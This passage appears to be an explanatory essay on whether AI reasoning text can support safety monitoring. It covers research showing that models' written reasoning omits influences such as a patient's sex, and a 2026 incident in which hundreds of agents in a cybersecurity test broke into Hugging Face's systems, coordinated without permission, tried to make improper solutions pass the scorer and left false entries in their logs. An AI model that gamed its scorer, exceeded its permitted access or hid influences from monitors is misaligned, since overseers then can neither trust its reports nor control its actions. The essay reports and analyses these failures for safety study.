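A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, because it only has to copy a letter. Some researchers therefore object that the hint test is an unfair test of reasoning text. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, judges the text by whether it contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, which is a lower standard than complete faithfulness. Its experiments suggest that the text might meet this standard. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that a model uses for work requiring memory or planning, where the model has to write down any intermediate result it will need later.

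Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model cannot do the task without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accepted that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks where the reasoning wasn't needed, and looked for failures on tasks where it was. They called the reasoning necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it.

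One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details. To find out whether a detail mattered, Bürger and colleagues compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with that detail (p₁) and without it (p₀). The detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose a model is right in 50% of runs when the record states the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then R = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%, so at least 20% of the correct answers depend on that information. If the reasoning acknowledges the patient's sex in only 1% of the correct answers, it omits that influence in at least 19% of them. This calculation also corrects a weakness of the simple hint test, which can count answer changes that would have happened without the hint.

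On the real task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the stated reasoning. An improper influence could go unmentioned in the same way, though the omission isn't evidence of a bad diagnosis, since a patient's sex can be a useful medical clue.

Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the written reasoning that a whole task requires from what a single influence on the answer requires. A model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but may then take the patient's age into account in a single run of the network. The written reasoning is necessary for the answer, but it need not show the effect of age. An air traffic agent could likewise have to write out the distances between aircraft and still prefer to turn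 the smaller one without saying so.

They expect monitoring to work when the influence itself takes many consecutive steps, unless training has taught the model to hide or garble its reasoning. That seems plausible, because it should be harder for an agent to carry out a plan that takes days without notes than to act on a slight preference without them. But it is a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from four models in two families working on harmless tasks.

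### Explaining an incident from its records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish why. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission. About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

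An agent's "motive" here means the aim that it states in its reasoning and that its actions serve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the early account, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make improper solutions pass.

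Part of the evidence is a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

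Nearly all the agents had the first reason and most also had the second, so these counts alone are barely evidence for one account over the other. When the classification allowed only one main motive per agent, that motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and often found these two motives hard to separate.

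The agents' other actions are better evidence. They had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test expected, so stealing answers would have gained them little. In the days before the attack, most of their joint activity went into making their answers look legitimate to the scorer. Their reasoning shows that they did this because they believed the scorer was checking how they had obtained an answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check. Someone who had only a list of the agents' actions would have struggled to guess that so much of their effort was based on a mistake.

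METR estimates that the records cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity. At least 96 of them contain false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but the agents may not have expected the scorer to read it. If so, the reasoning may be more candid than the record of actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

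No human could have read all this in six days, since many single records ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These readers made mistakes that took time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious code change without making clear that the change's label was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the readers had misled it on purpose. The stated motive therefore depends on the original reasoning, on another model's selection and summary of it, and on the investigators' judgement of both.

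The investigators also could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. Ideally, they would have restarted agents from their records just before they joined, added a statement that the scorer checks only the final answer, and seen whether they still joined. If far fewer had, that would have been strong evidence for METR's account. Without such an experiment, the account is the best available reading of a large set of documents. It also covers only what the agents were trying to do, because the investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour.

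### Reasoning text as evidence of safety

Developers already use reasoning text to monitor their agents. OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on the day it connected its agents with the attack. In it, the company reports that agents working for long periods have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It paused internal access to one such model after its earlier tests had missed several new kinds of failure, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

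*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a safety case based on such monitoring would need. The model must put its reasoning into words, and those words must not be a code that only the model can use. If either condition fails, developers need another way to recover readable reasoning. The written reasoning does not have to be completely faithful. It can include irrelevant reasoning and omit reasoning about harmless tasks, as long as dangerous reasoning remains visible.

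This standard is sensible, but it is hard to show that a system meets it. Reasoning that sets out a plan to cheat is good evidence of a problem and helps developers locate it, but the absence of anything suspicious is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, as the unacknowledged hints show.

Longer tasks make a bad plan easier to detect only if the omissions are accidental. Suppose an agent is following a bad plan and each step of its written reasoning has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of revealing it. Over 20 independent steps, the chance that at least one reveals the plan is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if the model never writes down a certain influence, as was almost the case with the patient's sex, reading 20 steps is no more likely to reveal that influence than reading one.

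OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that developers need ways to check a model's aims besides reading its reasoning.

Some of the additional evidence can come from behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company first wanted to do smaller-scale training and evaluations, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. While expanding its monitoring of reasoning, OpenAI also required the strictest security safeguards for work with Astra and cybersecurity models, and left many other workloads paused until they met the new standard. This containment works like the monitor that can overrule a collision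 avoidance network. As long as the barrier holds, it stops an agent from attacking outside systems, even if the agent's stated reasoning is incomplete.
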